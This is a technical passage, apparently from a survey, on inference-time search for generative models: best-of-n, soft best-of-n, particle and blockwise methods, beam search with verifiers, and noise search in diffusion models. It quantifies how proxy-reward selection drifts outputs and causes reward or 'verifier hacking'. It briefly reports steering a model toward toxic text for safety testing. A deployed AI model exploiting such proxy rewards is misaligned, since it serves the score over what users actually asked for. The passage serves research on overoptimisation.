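For the fly prompt, suppose that every picture with a fly scores 5 on the aesthetic predictor and every picture without one scores 6. At β = 1, an extra point of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by e, or 2.72. The share of pictures without a fly then rises from 10% to 23%. The drift of a tilted distribution is

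KL(π_β ‖ p) = β · E_π[r] − log Z

where E_π is the average over the tilted distribution. In this case it comes to 0.07 nats.

Unlike hard best-of-n, tilting depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. A β that works for an aesthetic score from 1 to 10 may therefore do almost nothing with a CLIPScore that varies by a few hundredths.

Sampling exactly from the tilted distribution is difficult because a language model would have to sum over every possible continuation of a text to choose its next token (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, 2025). Practical methods approximate the distribution using a limited number of samples.

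### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs from the generator, as before, but picks the winner at random. It returns output i with probability

exp(β·r_i) / Σ_j exp(β·r_j)

With β = 1 and three candidates that score 5, 5 and 6, the chances of being picked are 21%, 21% and 58%. As β falls to zero, the chances become equal, so the search returns an ordinary output with no drift. As β grows without limit, the method becomes hard best-of-n, which always picks the highest-scoring candidate.

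The third limit keeps β fixed and increases n. In a very large pool, each kind of output appears about as often as the reference distribution predicts, so picking from the pool in proportion to exp(β·r) is the same as sampling from the tilted distribution. Increasing n improves the approximation but doesn't change the tilted distribution.

The simplest case has two equally likely outputs with rewards 0 and 1. At β = 1, the tilted distribution returns the better output 73% of the time, a drift of 0.11 nats. The table compares this ceiling, in nats, with the exact drift at several values of n, with two upper estimates, and with hard selection from the same two outputs.

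| n | Soft best-of-n, β = 1 | Average estimate from the weights | Bound from the reward range | Hard best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.055 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 0.108 | 0.110 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| no limit | 0.111 | 0.111 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The drift from hard selection levels off here only because outputs repeat. For continuous images, it would keep growing with log n, while the drift from soft selection would still be bounded.

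### Bounds on the drift

The bound from the reward range is due to Aminian and colleagues. If rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, the drift of soft best-of-n is at most

log [ n / ( 1 + (n−1)·exp(−β·Rmax) ) ]

One way to derive the bound is to find the most the search can raise the probability of a single output. The search multiplies this probability by a factor of n times the output's average chance of being selected over n−1 others. That chance is highest when the output has reward Rmax and all the others have reward 0, which gives exactly the fraction inside the logarithm. The drift is an average of the logarithms of these factors, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

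The bound is zero at β = 0 because there is no selection. As β grows, it tends to log n, slightly above the exact formula for hard best-of-n. As n grows, it tends to β·Rmax, which is a ceiling on the drift but often far too high. In the two-output example, this ceiling is 1 nat, nine times the true limit. The bound is loose because its derivation assumes that every selected output has the maximum reward and that all its competitors have the lowest possible reward, while most selected outputs meet neither condition.

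Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis proved a sharper result in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (October 2026). For every n, the drift of soft best-of-n is at most the drift of the tilted distribution it targets. A search with few draws may fall short of the target but cannot drift further than it. The result requires the target's drift to be finite, but the reward doesn't need a maximum.

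The target's drift is usually unknown, because calculating it requires averages over all outputs. Phan and colleagues therefore also analyse an estimate that uses only the selection probabilities λ_i of the n candidates:

D = Σ λ_i · log(n·λ_i)

D is zero when all candidates have equal chances and log n when one candidate is certain to win. Its average over many pools is an upper bound on the actual drift at that n, and exceeds the drift of the tilted distribution by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats. The true maximum excess is probably smaller, since a numerical search suggested about 0.15. In the two-output example, the average does not exceed the limit at any n in the table.

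This estimate is especially useful for image models, whose divergences are otherwise hard to compute. It uses reward scores rather than image probabilities, and its proof covers continuous outputs. It requires several pools of n images for each prompt. In the paper's simulations, 16 pools were enough for a reliable upper bound, and 64 gave a value very close to the true average.

Phan and colleagues also tested how the drift depends on which outputs have high rewards. They used a reference distribution over eight outcomes, few enough to calculate every divergence exactly, and four sets of rewards between 0 and 1. At one extreme, likely outcomes had the high rewards, and at the other, rare ones did. The tilted distribution drifted much further when rare outcomes had the high rewards. The estimate from the weights tracked this difference closely. The bound from the reward range did not reflect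 it, because that bound depends only on n, β and Rmax. With β = 12, for example, it approaches 12 nats whichever outcomes have the high rewards.

A two-outcome example illustrates the size of the effect. One kind of output has reward 1, everything else has reward 0, and β = 5. If the rewarded kind makes up 90% of ordinary outputs, the ceiling on drift is 0.10 nats. If it makes up 1%, the ceiling is 2.09 nats. The older bound is 5 nats in both cases.

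A higher ceiling on drift also takes more draws to reach. Phan and colleagues cite an earlier result that importance sampling, the statistical method behind soft best-of-n, needs on the order of exp(KL(π_β ‖ p)) draws. That is about 8 draws for a target at 2.09 nats and 22,000 for one at 10 nats. With a large β and a few dozen draws, the drift may never level off, and soft best-of-n will behave much like hard best-of-n.

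### How hard selection relates to the tilted distribution

Hard best-of-n can also come very close to a tilted distribution, but one whose β rises with n. Balasundaram and Rameshwar found that, for a single output with continuous rewards, the two distributions are identical if and only if the rewards have a maximum and the shortfall below it follows an exponential distribution, with many small shortfalls and few large ones. The matching β is then n−1 divided by the average shortfall. With an average shortfall of half a point, best-of-10 is the tilted distribution for β = 18 and best-of-100 the one for β = 198.

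For long texts they proved a more general but looser match. They consider texts of m tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time), where each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier text and the reward is a sum of local terms. If both methods are allowed δ nats of drift per token, which gives best-of-n exp(mδ) draws, the divergence between them, divided by m, goes to zero as the text gets longer. The total divergence may still grow, but more slowly than the text. The number of draws is also impractical for most uses. A text of 100 tokens at 0.1 nats per token already requires about 22,000.

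Best-of-Poisson, proposed by Khalaf and colleagues, gets closer to the tilted distribution with a small change to hard selection. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many draws. If the reward is an output's rank u between 0 and 1, the density of the returned rank is

(μu + 1) · exp(μ(u−1))

The exponential is the shape of a tilted distribution, and the factor in front varies slowly by comparison. The drift is

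KL = e^(−μ−1) · [Ei(μ+1) − Ei(1)] / μ + log(μ+1) − 1

where Ei is the exponential integral, a standard function available in numerical libraries. At μ = 9, which means ten draws on average, this gives 1.32 nats and an average rank of 0.901. Ordinary best-of-10 has 1.40 nats and 0.909. Khalaf and colleagues compared Best-of-Poisson numerically with the tilted distribution that has the same average rank, and its extra drift never exceeded 0.007 nats. Hard best-of-10 is also close by this measure, with an excess of about 0.005 nats. So the practical advantage of the Poisson version is mainly that μ can take any positive value, whereas n must be a whole number.

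Drift under Best-of-Poisson generally has no upper limit. Its formula includes log(μ+1), so drift grows with the logarithm of the average number of draws, as it does under hard selection. Each μ approximates a different tilted distribution, whose β rises with μ. Drift levels off only if the user fixes β and uses the extra computation to approximate that one distribution.

### Particle methods for diffusion models

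Soft best-of-n completes every candidate before scoring any, which wastes computation when good outputs are rare. Diffusion models allow earlier decisions because the network predicts a clean image at every step. Particle methods use these predictions to keep, copy or drop partial images, called particles.

*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called Feynman–Kac steering. It starts k particles from separate noise samples. At a few chosen steps, it predicts a clean image from each particle, scores the prediction, and draws k new particles from the current set with replacement, using the scores as weights. If four particles have chances of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% on each draw, the first gets 2.8 copies on average and the last usually disappears. Generation then continues with fresh noise, so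 copies of the same partial image can develop into different pictures.

A particle's weights across all the selection steps must multiply to exp(β·r) for the finished image. One choice is to weight each particle by the exponential of β times the change in its predicted reward since the last selection. An early lead then counts only once, because later weights depend only on later changes. With any weights that satisfy the rule, the particles' distribution converges to the tilted distribution as k grows. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same kind of target distribution for image and text diffusion models.

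When k is small, the quality of the early scores matters a great deal. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal score for a partial image as the logarithm of the average of exp(β·r) over all the finished images it could become. Most particle methods score the predicted clean image, which may still be too blurry to resemble any of those finished images. Madhow and colleagues also describe a way to sample the tilted distribution exactly if the ideal scores are known, by proposing each denoising step repeatedly and accepting it with a probability that depends on the score. But the number of proposals can grow exponentially with β, and they note that existing theory for particle methods applies only as k becomes large.

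Practical searches are far from that limit. In a toy problem, *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) used 100,000 particles per model, and stronger steering moved more of the output towards the higher-reward peak. Singhal and colleagues used four particles for text-to-image generation, with β = 10 and a reward between −2 and 2. An extra half point of reward then multiplies a particle's weight by about 150, so the selection is nearly hard. For their main results, they reported only the highest-scoring of the four finished images. This adds hard best-of-n to the steering, so the reported images would not follow the tilted distribution even with unlimited particles.

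The theorem of Phan and colleagues doesn't cover these methods either, since it assumes independent, complete draws from the reference. In one text experiment, Singhal and colleagues steered a diffusion model towards toxic language, which developers may want to do to test a model's safety. With eight particles, the share of toxic outputs rose from 0.3% to 64.7%. Hard best-of-8 could have reached at most 2.4%, whatever the reward. Based only on the shares of toxic and non-toxic outputs, the steered model's drift is at least 3.1 nats, while the formula for best-of-8 gives 1.2. The number of particles is therefore a poor guide to reference drift when selection happens repeatedly.

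### Evidence on overoptimisation

In the image experiments, Singhal and colleagues searched on ImageReward and measured agreement with the prompt separately, using GenEval's object detectors. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the GenEval score was 0.51 without search, 0.62 with best-of-4 and 0.63 with four steered particles. The corresponding ImageReward scores were 0.37, 0.89 and 1.01. The search moved images towards the prompt, as one would hope when the reward takes the prompt as input, but best-of-4 achieved most of the gain. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, steering again beat best-of-4 on ImageReward and GenEval but scored marginally lower on HPS, a human preference score (0.263 against 0.265). A search with four particles is short, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of stronger selection.

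The aesthetic predictor is a harder test because it ignores the prompt. Kim, Kim and Park (2025) used it in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, with a particle method that also follows the reward's gradient. At each step, the method moves every particle towards a higher predicted score, then adjusts the particles' weights to account for the move. Because early predictions are unreliable, the method multiplies β by a factor that rises gradually from 0 to 1 during generation, a technique called tempering.

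Without tempering, the search overoptimised even with 32 particles, ending with a low score on ImageReward, which it had not used for selection. With tempering, four or eight particles were enough for high scores on both measures. Both versions aim at the same tilted distribution, so the target alone cannot explain the difference, and the approximation is the likelier cause. With a single particle, for instance, the correction has no effect because there is no other particle to choose, so the output follows the gradient. Kim and colleagues prove that tempering never raises an upper bound on the error for large numbers of particles, which is weaker than proving that the error itself falls.

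They also compared their method with SEIKO, which fine-tunes the generator, giving each method 1,024 queries to the aesthetic predictor. In one pair of runs, the particle method and SEIKO reached similar aesthetic scores (6.77 and 6.88), but their ImageReward scores were 1.25 and −0.31. This is good evidence that two methods can reach nearly the same proxy reward with very different side effects. The comparison did not include best-of-n, so it doesn't show that particles are safer than best-of-n.

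### What a ceiling leaves open

A ceiling on reference drift gives some protection against prompt drift. Soft best-of-n can multiply the probability of any kind of output by at most exp(β·Rmax), however many samples it draws. If 1% of ordinary outputs violate the prompt and β·Rmax = 1, at most 2.7% of soft best-of-n outputs can violate it, compared with up to 47% for hard best-of-64.

The protection disappears quickly as β grows. Suppose the reward is as wrong as possible, giving 1 to every violation and 0 to everything else. The tilted distribution then contains 60% violations at β = 5 and 99.6% at β = 10. Drift is still capped, at 2.1 and 4.6 nats respectively, but at those caps most outputs ignore the prompt. Extra draws make this worse because they bring the search closer to this distribution. Choosing a safe β requires some data on the true reward.

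Changing the reward can help where a limit on drift does not. Kim and colleagues used a weighted sum of the aesthetic score and CLIPScore as the search reward for the prompt "classic cars on a city street with people and a dog". The images consistently included the dog only when the weight on the aesthetic score was below 0.9.

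## Selection repeated during generation: drift that adds up over steps

A search can also select among partial outputs. It might compare four openings for a text, keep the best one and continue from there. Each selection can add as much drift from the reference as a complete best-of-n search, so the total can grow in proportion to the number of selections, even if the amount of generated text stays the same.

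### Selecting a text block by block

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a blockwise version of best-of-n. The generator writes n candidate blocks of, say, 16 tokens, a scorer rates them, and the generator writes n continuations of the highest-rated block. This repeats until the text ends. Because the scorer has to judge unfinished text, Mudgal and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the reward the text would get if the generator completed it without further search.

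The chain rule for KL divergence shows how the drift adds up. Split a text into its first block z and the remainder s. The log-ratio for the whole text is the log-ratio for z plus the log-ratio for s given z. Averaging over the texts the search returns gives

KL(q(z,s) ‖ p(z,s)) = KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + E_z[ KL(q(s|z) ‖ p(s|z)) ]

The first term on the right is the drift of one best-of-n search over blocks, so it is at most log n − (n−1)/n. Applying the same step to the remainder splits off the second block, then the third. For a text of L tokens in blocks of M tokens, Beirami and colleagues prove in this way that

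KL ≤ E[⌈L/M⌉] · ( log n − (n−1)/n )

where ⌈L/M⌉ is the number of blocks, counting an incomplete last one. The average is over texts from the search, not ordinary texts, so a reward that favours long answers also raises the bound. The proof works for any way of scoring the blocks.

With eight blocks and four candidates for each, the bound is 8 × 0.636, or about 5.1 nats. A single selection would need roughly 440 complete outputs to reach the same bound, but the blockwise search generates only 32 blocks, as much text as four complete outputs. The table shows the effect of cutting the same text into more or fewer blocks, always with four candidates per block.

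| Selections | Upper bound on drift (nats) | Complete texts for the same bound with one selection | Generation cost (complete texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 34 | 4 |
| 8 | 5.09 | 440 | 4 |
| 16 | 10.18 | 72,000 | 4 |
| 32 | 20.36 | 1.9 billion | 4 |

Only the number of scorer calls rises from row to row, so the compute used for generation is a poor predictor of how far a blockwise search could drift.

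These figures are upper bounds, and the true drift may be much lower. Candidates are duplicates far more often when they are short blocks than when they are complete texts, which reduces drift. Suppose one continuation has a probability of 95% and the only alternative scores higher. Selecting among four candidates then adds 0.12 nats of drift, while the bound is 0.64. As blocks get shorter, the bound grows faster and becomes looser.

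Published drift figures for blockwise search are often these upper bounds. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives bounds of 2.9, 9.4, 18.1 and 27.7 nats for 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates per 16-token block. Dividing these by the single-selection formula gives an average of about 15 blocks per answer. The paper reports bounds because the divergence itself was not straightforward to evaluate. Mudgal and colleagues limit their comparisons to values below 10 nats, citing earlier evidence of marked overfitting beyond that point. A search with a bound of 18 nats may still have a divergence below 10.

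Blockwise selection is attractive in practice because it needs fewer candidates. Mudgal and colleagues matched the reward of ordinary best-of-n with up to ten times fewer, and Beirami and colleagues remark that blockwise search generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with an n ten times smaller. The factor of ten comes from experiments and isn't part of the theorem. Blockwise selection therefore reduces computation, but the drift at a given reward stays about the same.

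Prompt drift can compound in the same way. Choosing the best of n candidates once multiplies the probability of any output by at most n, but doing so at each of eight steps can multiply it by up to n⁸, which is 65,536 for four candidates. Suppose each of eight paragraphs has an independent 30% chance of being off topic. Without selection, about 0.007% of texts are then off topic throughout. If these texts score higher on the reward, choosing the best of four complete texts raises their share to at most 0.03%. Generating four candidates for each paragraph and choosing an off-topic one whenever there is one raises it to 11%.

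### Beam search with a process reward model

Beam search keeps several partial outputs instead of one. In mathematical reasoning, these are unfinished solutions. The language model proposes several next steps for each, a process reward model (a scorer trained to judge intermediate steps) rates them, and the search keeps the highest-rated partial solutions. The theorem above doesn't directly cover beam search, because continuations of different partial solutions compete with one another. But beam search also selects at every step, so the scorer's influence can again build up.

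The beam search studies below measure accuracy but not KL divergence, so a loss of accuracy is only indirect evidence of drift. A search can also drift a long way and become more accurate if the scorer favours correct solutions.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested beam search with a small generator, Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B Instruct, and a larger process reward model, Qwen2.5 Math PRM 7B. The search kept N partial solutions and considered N candidate next steps for each, with N raised from 1 to 8. The test used 100 problems from each of three benchmarks: MATH, the harder OlympiadBench, and SciQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When the search ranked partial solutions by the product of their step scores, accuracy started to fall at around N = 5 on OlympiadBench and N = 3 on SciQA. On MATH, beam search stayed competitive with the other methods.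 These turning points are approximate because each benchmark had only 100 problems.

Fadeeva and colleagues attribute the difference to the verifier, which was trained on data from MATH's training problems. Their larger test, with N = 5 and 500 to 675 problems per benchmark, shows in more detail where the errors arise. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | SciQA |
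|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 |
| Beam search on step scores, highest score wins | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| Beam search on step scores, majority vote at the end | 78.4 | 41.1 | 62.1 |
| Beam search on predicted success, highest score wins | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency | 81.1 | 45.0 | 70.3 |

On SciQA, beam search on step scores scored 11 points lower than a single sample, although it generated about 34 times as many tokens on average across the benchmarks. Replacing the verifier's final choice with a majority vote raised the score by 17 points. Both versions select partial solutions in the same way, so drift over the earlier steps can't fully explain the loss. Most of it seems to come from letting the verifier choose among finished solutions.

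The result also depends on what the score measures. In one OlympiadBench problem about a sequence of integers, beam search kept writing out terms, up to the 21st, without starting the proof. Each line was correct, and the verifier scored almost all of them 1.000. The fourth row of the table uses a different score, from a model trained to predict whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer. On SciQA, this score raised accuracy by 20 points with the same number of partial solutions and candidates.

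Fadeeva and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the verifier's scores before converting them to probabilities, using the same subsets of 100 problems. Accuracy generally fell as the noise increased, and on SciQA it fell considerably more for beam search than for their own method, verifier-guided self-consistency.

That method replaces the strict ranking with a random choice. It proposes one next step at a time and accepts it with a probability equal to the product of the two scores raised to a power α. If it rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, weighted by score. It builds five solutions independently and takes a majority vote. It aims to sample from a tilted distribution, where α sets the strength of selection. In practice its samples did not closely follow that distribution, because it rejected all five proposals at 46% of steps with α = 1 and 71% with α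 = 20. Its best average accuracy over five benchmarks was 63.1%, at α = 10, compared with 47.9% for one sample.

Beam search also produced solutions that resembled one another. On a scale where 0 means identical wording, the diversity of the five solutions to a MATH problem was 0.15 for beam search on step scores and 0.49 for independent samples. This is limited evidence of reference drift because the measure compares solutions only within a single run. Five copies of one ordinary solution would have a diversity of 0 without any drift.

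*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared two scorers under the same beam search, with widths from 1 to 4, on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. At width k, the search chose among k² candidate steps. One scorer was a process reward model, and the other was perplexity, which measures how confident the generator is in its own text. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from width 1 to width 4.

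| Generator | Perplexity | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 0 | +3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral 7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |

Dalal and colleagues attribute the losses to overestimation. If each score is the true quality plus random noise of spread σ, selecting the highest-scoring of n wrong candidates overestimates its quality by roughly σ·√(2 log n). That overestimate can exceed the real advantage of a correct candidate.

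This explains why a wider search helps little when the scorer is noisy, but not why accuracy fell below that of a single sample. In their model, correct steps score higher on average and all scores are equally noisy, so selection still slightly favours correct steps for any n. Very noisy scores would make the choice nearly random, but no less accurate than a single sample. The losses for Llama and Mistral suggest that perplexity systematically scores some kinds of wrong steps above correct ones, perhaps fluent steps that don't follow from the problem.

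### Selecting noise at every denoising step

When a diffusion model adds fresh noise during generation, the search can try several noises at each denoising step, predict the clean image that each would lead to, and continue with the best. The chain rule applies here too, with denoising steps in place of tokens. With 500 steps and only two candidates at each, the bound is 97 nats. This bound is looser than the one for text because it covers the whole sequence of noisy images. Discarding all but the final image can only reduce the divergence.

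In *CoDe*, Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) compared selection frequencies on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their reward favoured images that compress to small JPEG files. They checked the results with two metrics that the search did not use: CMMD, which measures the distance between sets of images, and CLIPScore. All values are relative to the generator without search.

| When the search selects | Reward | CMMD | CLIPScore |
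|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Once, among finished images | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.99 |
| Once per block of steps | 1.65 | 32.70 | 0.95 |
| At every step | 1.83 | 61.75 | 0.88 |

When selection was more frequent, reward and drift (measured by CMMD) were higher, and the outputs matched the prompt less well. This is better evidence of drift than the accuracy results, but because CMMD differs from KL divergence, it can't confirm that drift grows in proportion to the number of selections. In a two-dimensional toy problem with a distant reward, selecting at every step also made the outputs collapse almost to a single point.

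Drift was milder with the aesthetic predictor. Blockwise selection reached a relative reward of 1.27, compared with 1.10 for a single selection, while CMMD barely changed (6.60 against 6.41) and CLIPScore was 0.99 for both. FID rose from 1.98 to 2.59. Removing content the prompt describes can directly raise the compression reward, because plain, empty images make small files, whereas an attractive picture can still show the right subject.

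In *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, Ramesh and Mardani (2025) search more intensively at each step, starting from random noise and running 20 rounds with four candidates each. A candidate is fresh random noise 40% of the time and otherwise a small change to the current noise. The candidate with the best predicted image becomes the starting point for the next round. This takes 80 times as many function evaluations as generating one image without search. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised average brightness from 0.48 to 0.71, while best-of-4 reached 0.52.

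Ramesh and Mardani report only the rewards they searched on, with no held-out metric, so their evidence of drift comes from looking at the images. They describe searches for brightness or small files that shrank or hid the subject. With large changes to the noise, the search sometimes produced entirely white or single-colour images that ignored the prompt. The KL bound does not apply here, because it assumes that every candidate is an ordinary draw from the generator, and repeated small changes can lead to noise that the generator would almost never draw. Ramesh and Mardani nevertheless argue that search without gradients or training preserves the output distribution and avoids collapse. Their white images are a counterexample, since freezing the weights doesn't fix the distribution of the noise.

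Some selections matter more than others, but the KL bound counts a selection in the first step, when the image is almost pure noise, the same as one in the middle. Ramesh and Mardani found that the reward was most sensitive to changes at intermediate noise levels. Running the full 20 rounds only at those levels kept rewards within 0.04 of the original results and cut function evaluations by more than half.

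Repeated selection can also improve agreement with the prompt. When Ramesh and Mardani searched on the CLIP similarity between image and prompt, that similarity rose from 0.246 to 0.297. Of the searches they tried, only this one produced details such as "three rockhoppers in a line". *Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion* (2026) searches over both the starting noise and the noise added later, and scores images with ImageReward. As the search budget grew, both ImageReward and the detector-based GenEval score rose steadily.

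Using different scorers at different stages may stop one scorer's mistakes from building up. In *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) steered an unconditional image model towards a chosen object class. They followed one classifier's gradient during generation and then selected among the finished images. When they used the same classifier for both steps, with eight candidates, a third classifier recognised the intended class in 35.8% of images. Selecting with a second classifier instead raised this to 49.2%.

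## Searching an image model's starting noise by trial and selection

With a deterministic sampler, each starting noise produces one image, so a program can search for a good image by trying different noises and keeping those that score well. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, this search moved images only slightly away from the prompt when the reward ignored the text, and closer to the prompt when the reward considered the text. In later work with more intensive search, the target score kept rising past a certain point while a second measure of quality fell.

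### Three search procedures

Random Search is best-of-n applied to noises, so its reference drift follows the log n formula.

Zero-Order Search starts from one random noise, called the pivot, and improves it in rounds:

1. Choose N noises at a fixed distance λ from the pivot.
2. Generate an image from each noise and score it.
3. Make the noise with the best image the new pivot, and repeat.

The name comes from optimisation methods that use only the values of a function and not its gradient. Search over Paths works on partly denoised images instead:

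1. Draw N noises and denoise each one down to a chosen noise level σ.
2. Make M copies of each partial image and add different fresh noise to every copy, which raises the noise level by Δf.
3. Denoise the copies by Δb, which is slightly more than Δf. Score the clean image that the network predicts from each, and keep the best N.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise remains, then return the best of the N finished images.

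Ma and colleagues set σ to 0.11, Δf to 0.78 and Δb to 0.81, so each round ends 0.03 closer to a finished image. If 1 means pure noise, as is usual for this kind of model, the first round adds enough noise to take an almost finished image from 0.11 to 0.89, which probably preserves little more than its rough layout.

The second and third procedures are designed to search locally. Random Search can pick any starting noise, so increasing n moves its result directly toward the images that the verifier (the paper's term for the reward model) scores highest. Zero-Order Search can move only a short distance per round, and Search over Paths can reach only images that develop from the partial images it already has. Two runs of either procedure that begin with different noises should therefore end with different images, even if the same image would score highest in both.

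Locality doesn't guarantee a small reference drift, however. If each small change would leave the noise Gaussian without selection, the chain rule for repeated selection applies, and each round of Zero-Order Search with N neighbours can add up to log N − (N−1)/N nats. With the 96 images of the FLUX.1-dev searches and two neighbours per round, Zero-Order Search would run for 48 rounds, so its upper limit is 9.3 nats, compared with 3.57 for Random Search. The true figure may be far lower, but these limits don't show that the local method drifts less, so the case for it has to come from experiments.

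### Classifier scores on ImageNet

The first experiments used SiT-XL, which generates images from ImageNet class labels, such as dog breeds, instead of text prompts. Ma and colleagues used two image classifiers as verifiers, one built on CLIP and one on DINO, a model that learned to represent images without labels. The search kept the image with the highest classifier score for the requested class.

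As the number of candidates grew, FID got worse after a certain point, but the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier is confident about each image and the whole set covers many classes, kept improving. Precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose with more search, while recall, the share of real images that resemble some generated one, fell. The individual images were getting better while the set was losing variety, which would explain the worse FID.

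This happens because the search scores images one at a time. If a classifier is most confident about golden retrievers when they face the camera, each search for a golden retriever will tend to return a dog facing the camera. Over a thousand searches, the photographs of running and sleeping dogs disappear, even though no single choice is a mistake.

Ma and colleagues named this "verifier hacking", by analogy with reward hacking. Their ImageNet results showed reference drift but little sign of prompt drift, since the images presumably became easier to recognise as the requested class. This drift is a serious problem for someone generating a varied training set, but not for someone who wants one picture of a golden retriever.

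Both local procedures reduced the loss of variety while improving the Inception Score, which supports the argument for searching locally. The benefit depended on step size. With a large λ, Zero-Order Search reached the best Inception Score of the three step sizes tested, but its FID began to rise after about 1,000 function evaluations, or some 20 candidate images. Another remedy is a verifier that scores the whole set. In one test, the search added whichever candidates brought the set's statistics closest to those of real photographs, and FID improved substantially. But FID was also the target of that search, so the improvement shows that such a search can work but not that the images looked better.

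### Text prompts and the choice of verifier

The text experiments used FLUX.1-dev on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, with one returned image per prompt. Besides the searches on the aesthetic predictor and CLIPScore described earlier, Ma and colleagues ran searches on ImageReward and on an ensemble of all three. The ensemble ranks the candidates by each score and picks the one with the best average rank, so it doesn't have to combine scores on different scales. The table gives the averages for Random Search with 2,880 function evaluations, including the Gemini model's grades.

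| Search target | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

The aesthetic predictor and CLIPScore conflict only weakly, since searching on either one lowered the other by 2 to 3%. A change of 0.02 in CLIPScore over 200 images is also close to the precision of the reported figures, so DrawBench alone is weak evidence of prompt drift.

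T2I-CompBench is a better test. Its 1,800 prompts specify particular colours, shapes, textures, positions or numbers of objects, and it scores the images for most of them with question-answering and detection models that were not used in the search. The search budget here was 1,920 function evaluations, or 64 candidates per image.

| Search target | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position | Number | Complex prompts |
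|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.769 | 0.519 | 0.629 | 0.243 | 0.617 | 0.360 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.762 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.259 | 0.616 | 0.347 |
| CLIPScore | 0.801 | 0.572 | 0.701 | 0.299 | 0.646 | 0.370 |
| ImageReward | 0.830 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.315 | 0.679 | 0.381 |
| Ensemble | 0.820 | 0.596 | 0.720 | 0.304 | 0.662 | 0.375 |

Every searched row has nearly the same reference drift, about 3.2 nats, yet the texture score fell by 0.046 with one verifier and rose by 0.108 with another. The aesthetic predictor lowered five of the six scores, mostly by very little, and raised the position score. So prompt drift was small even with a reward that doesn't take the prompt as input, and its direction depended on the reward and on what the prompt specified. The drift was probably small because the predictor's score depends little on most of these details. There is no particular reason for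 it to score three apples above four, but it may well score some textures above others.

The ensemble came first on DrawBench and second to ImageReward in every T2I-CompBench category. Both results make sense, because the Gemini grade used on DrawBench includes originality and emotional effect, which an aesthetic score could help with, while T2I-CompBench checks only whether the picture shows what the prompt described. Averaging verifiers gives a balanced result, but a verifier that is irrelevant to the task reduces the others' influence on which image is selected.

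In these experiments, the local procedures had no clear advantage. With the aesthetic predictor as target, Zero-Order Search reached 6.33 and Search over Paths 6.31, compared with 6.38 for Random Search. Their CLIPScores were 0.69 and 0.70. Their Gemini grades were slightly lower than Random Search's for this target and the other three. Searching locally preserved the variety of a large set of images on ImageNet, but DrawBench has one image per prompt, and none of these measures would detect a loss of variety.

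### Do selected images stay within the learned distribution?

Ma and colleagues argue that search is safer than fine-tuning on the same reward. Earlier work found that extensive fine-tuning on aesthetic scores or CLIPScore can make a model produce only one type of high-reward image. Search leaves the network unchanged, so the selected images "remain within the learned data distribution", and the only change is that the typical image shifts towards what the verifier scores highly.

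Any single image from Random Search is an ordinary output of the generator, and choosing among 96 candidates makes any kind of image at most 96 times more likely. A bizarre image that FLUX would produce once in a million attempts can therefore appear at most about once in ten thousand searches. This limit protects against strange images. A method that pushes the noise along the reward's gradient has no such limit, which is how Zhai and colleagues explain the flyless fly.

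The argument doesn't hold for a set of images. The fall in recall on ImageNet means that some kinds of image became rare or vanished, even though the generator could have produced every image that remained. An ordinary image can also fail to match its prompt. For example, a picture without the requested fly can be well within the learned distribution.

The argument is even weaker for Zero-Order Search, because after the first round its candidates are variations on a selected noise rather than fresh draws. Ramesh and Mardani's blank white images came from a similar search.

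### What happens as the budget grows

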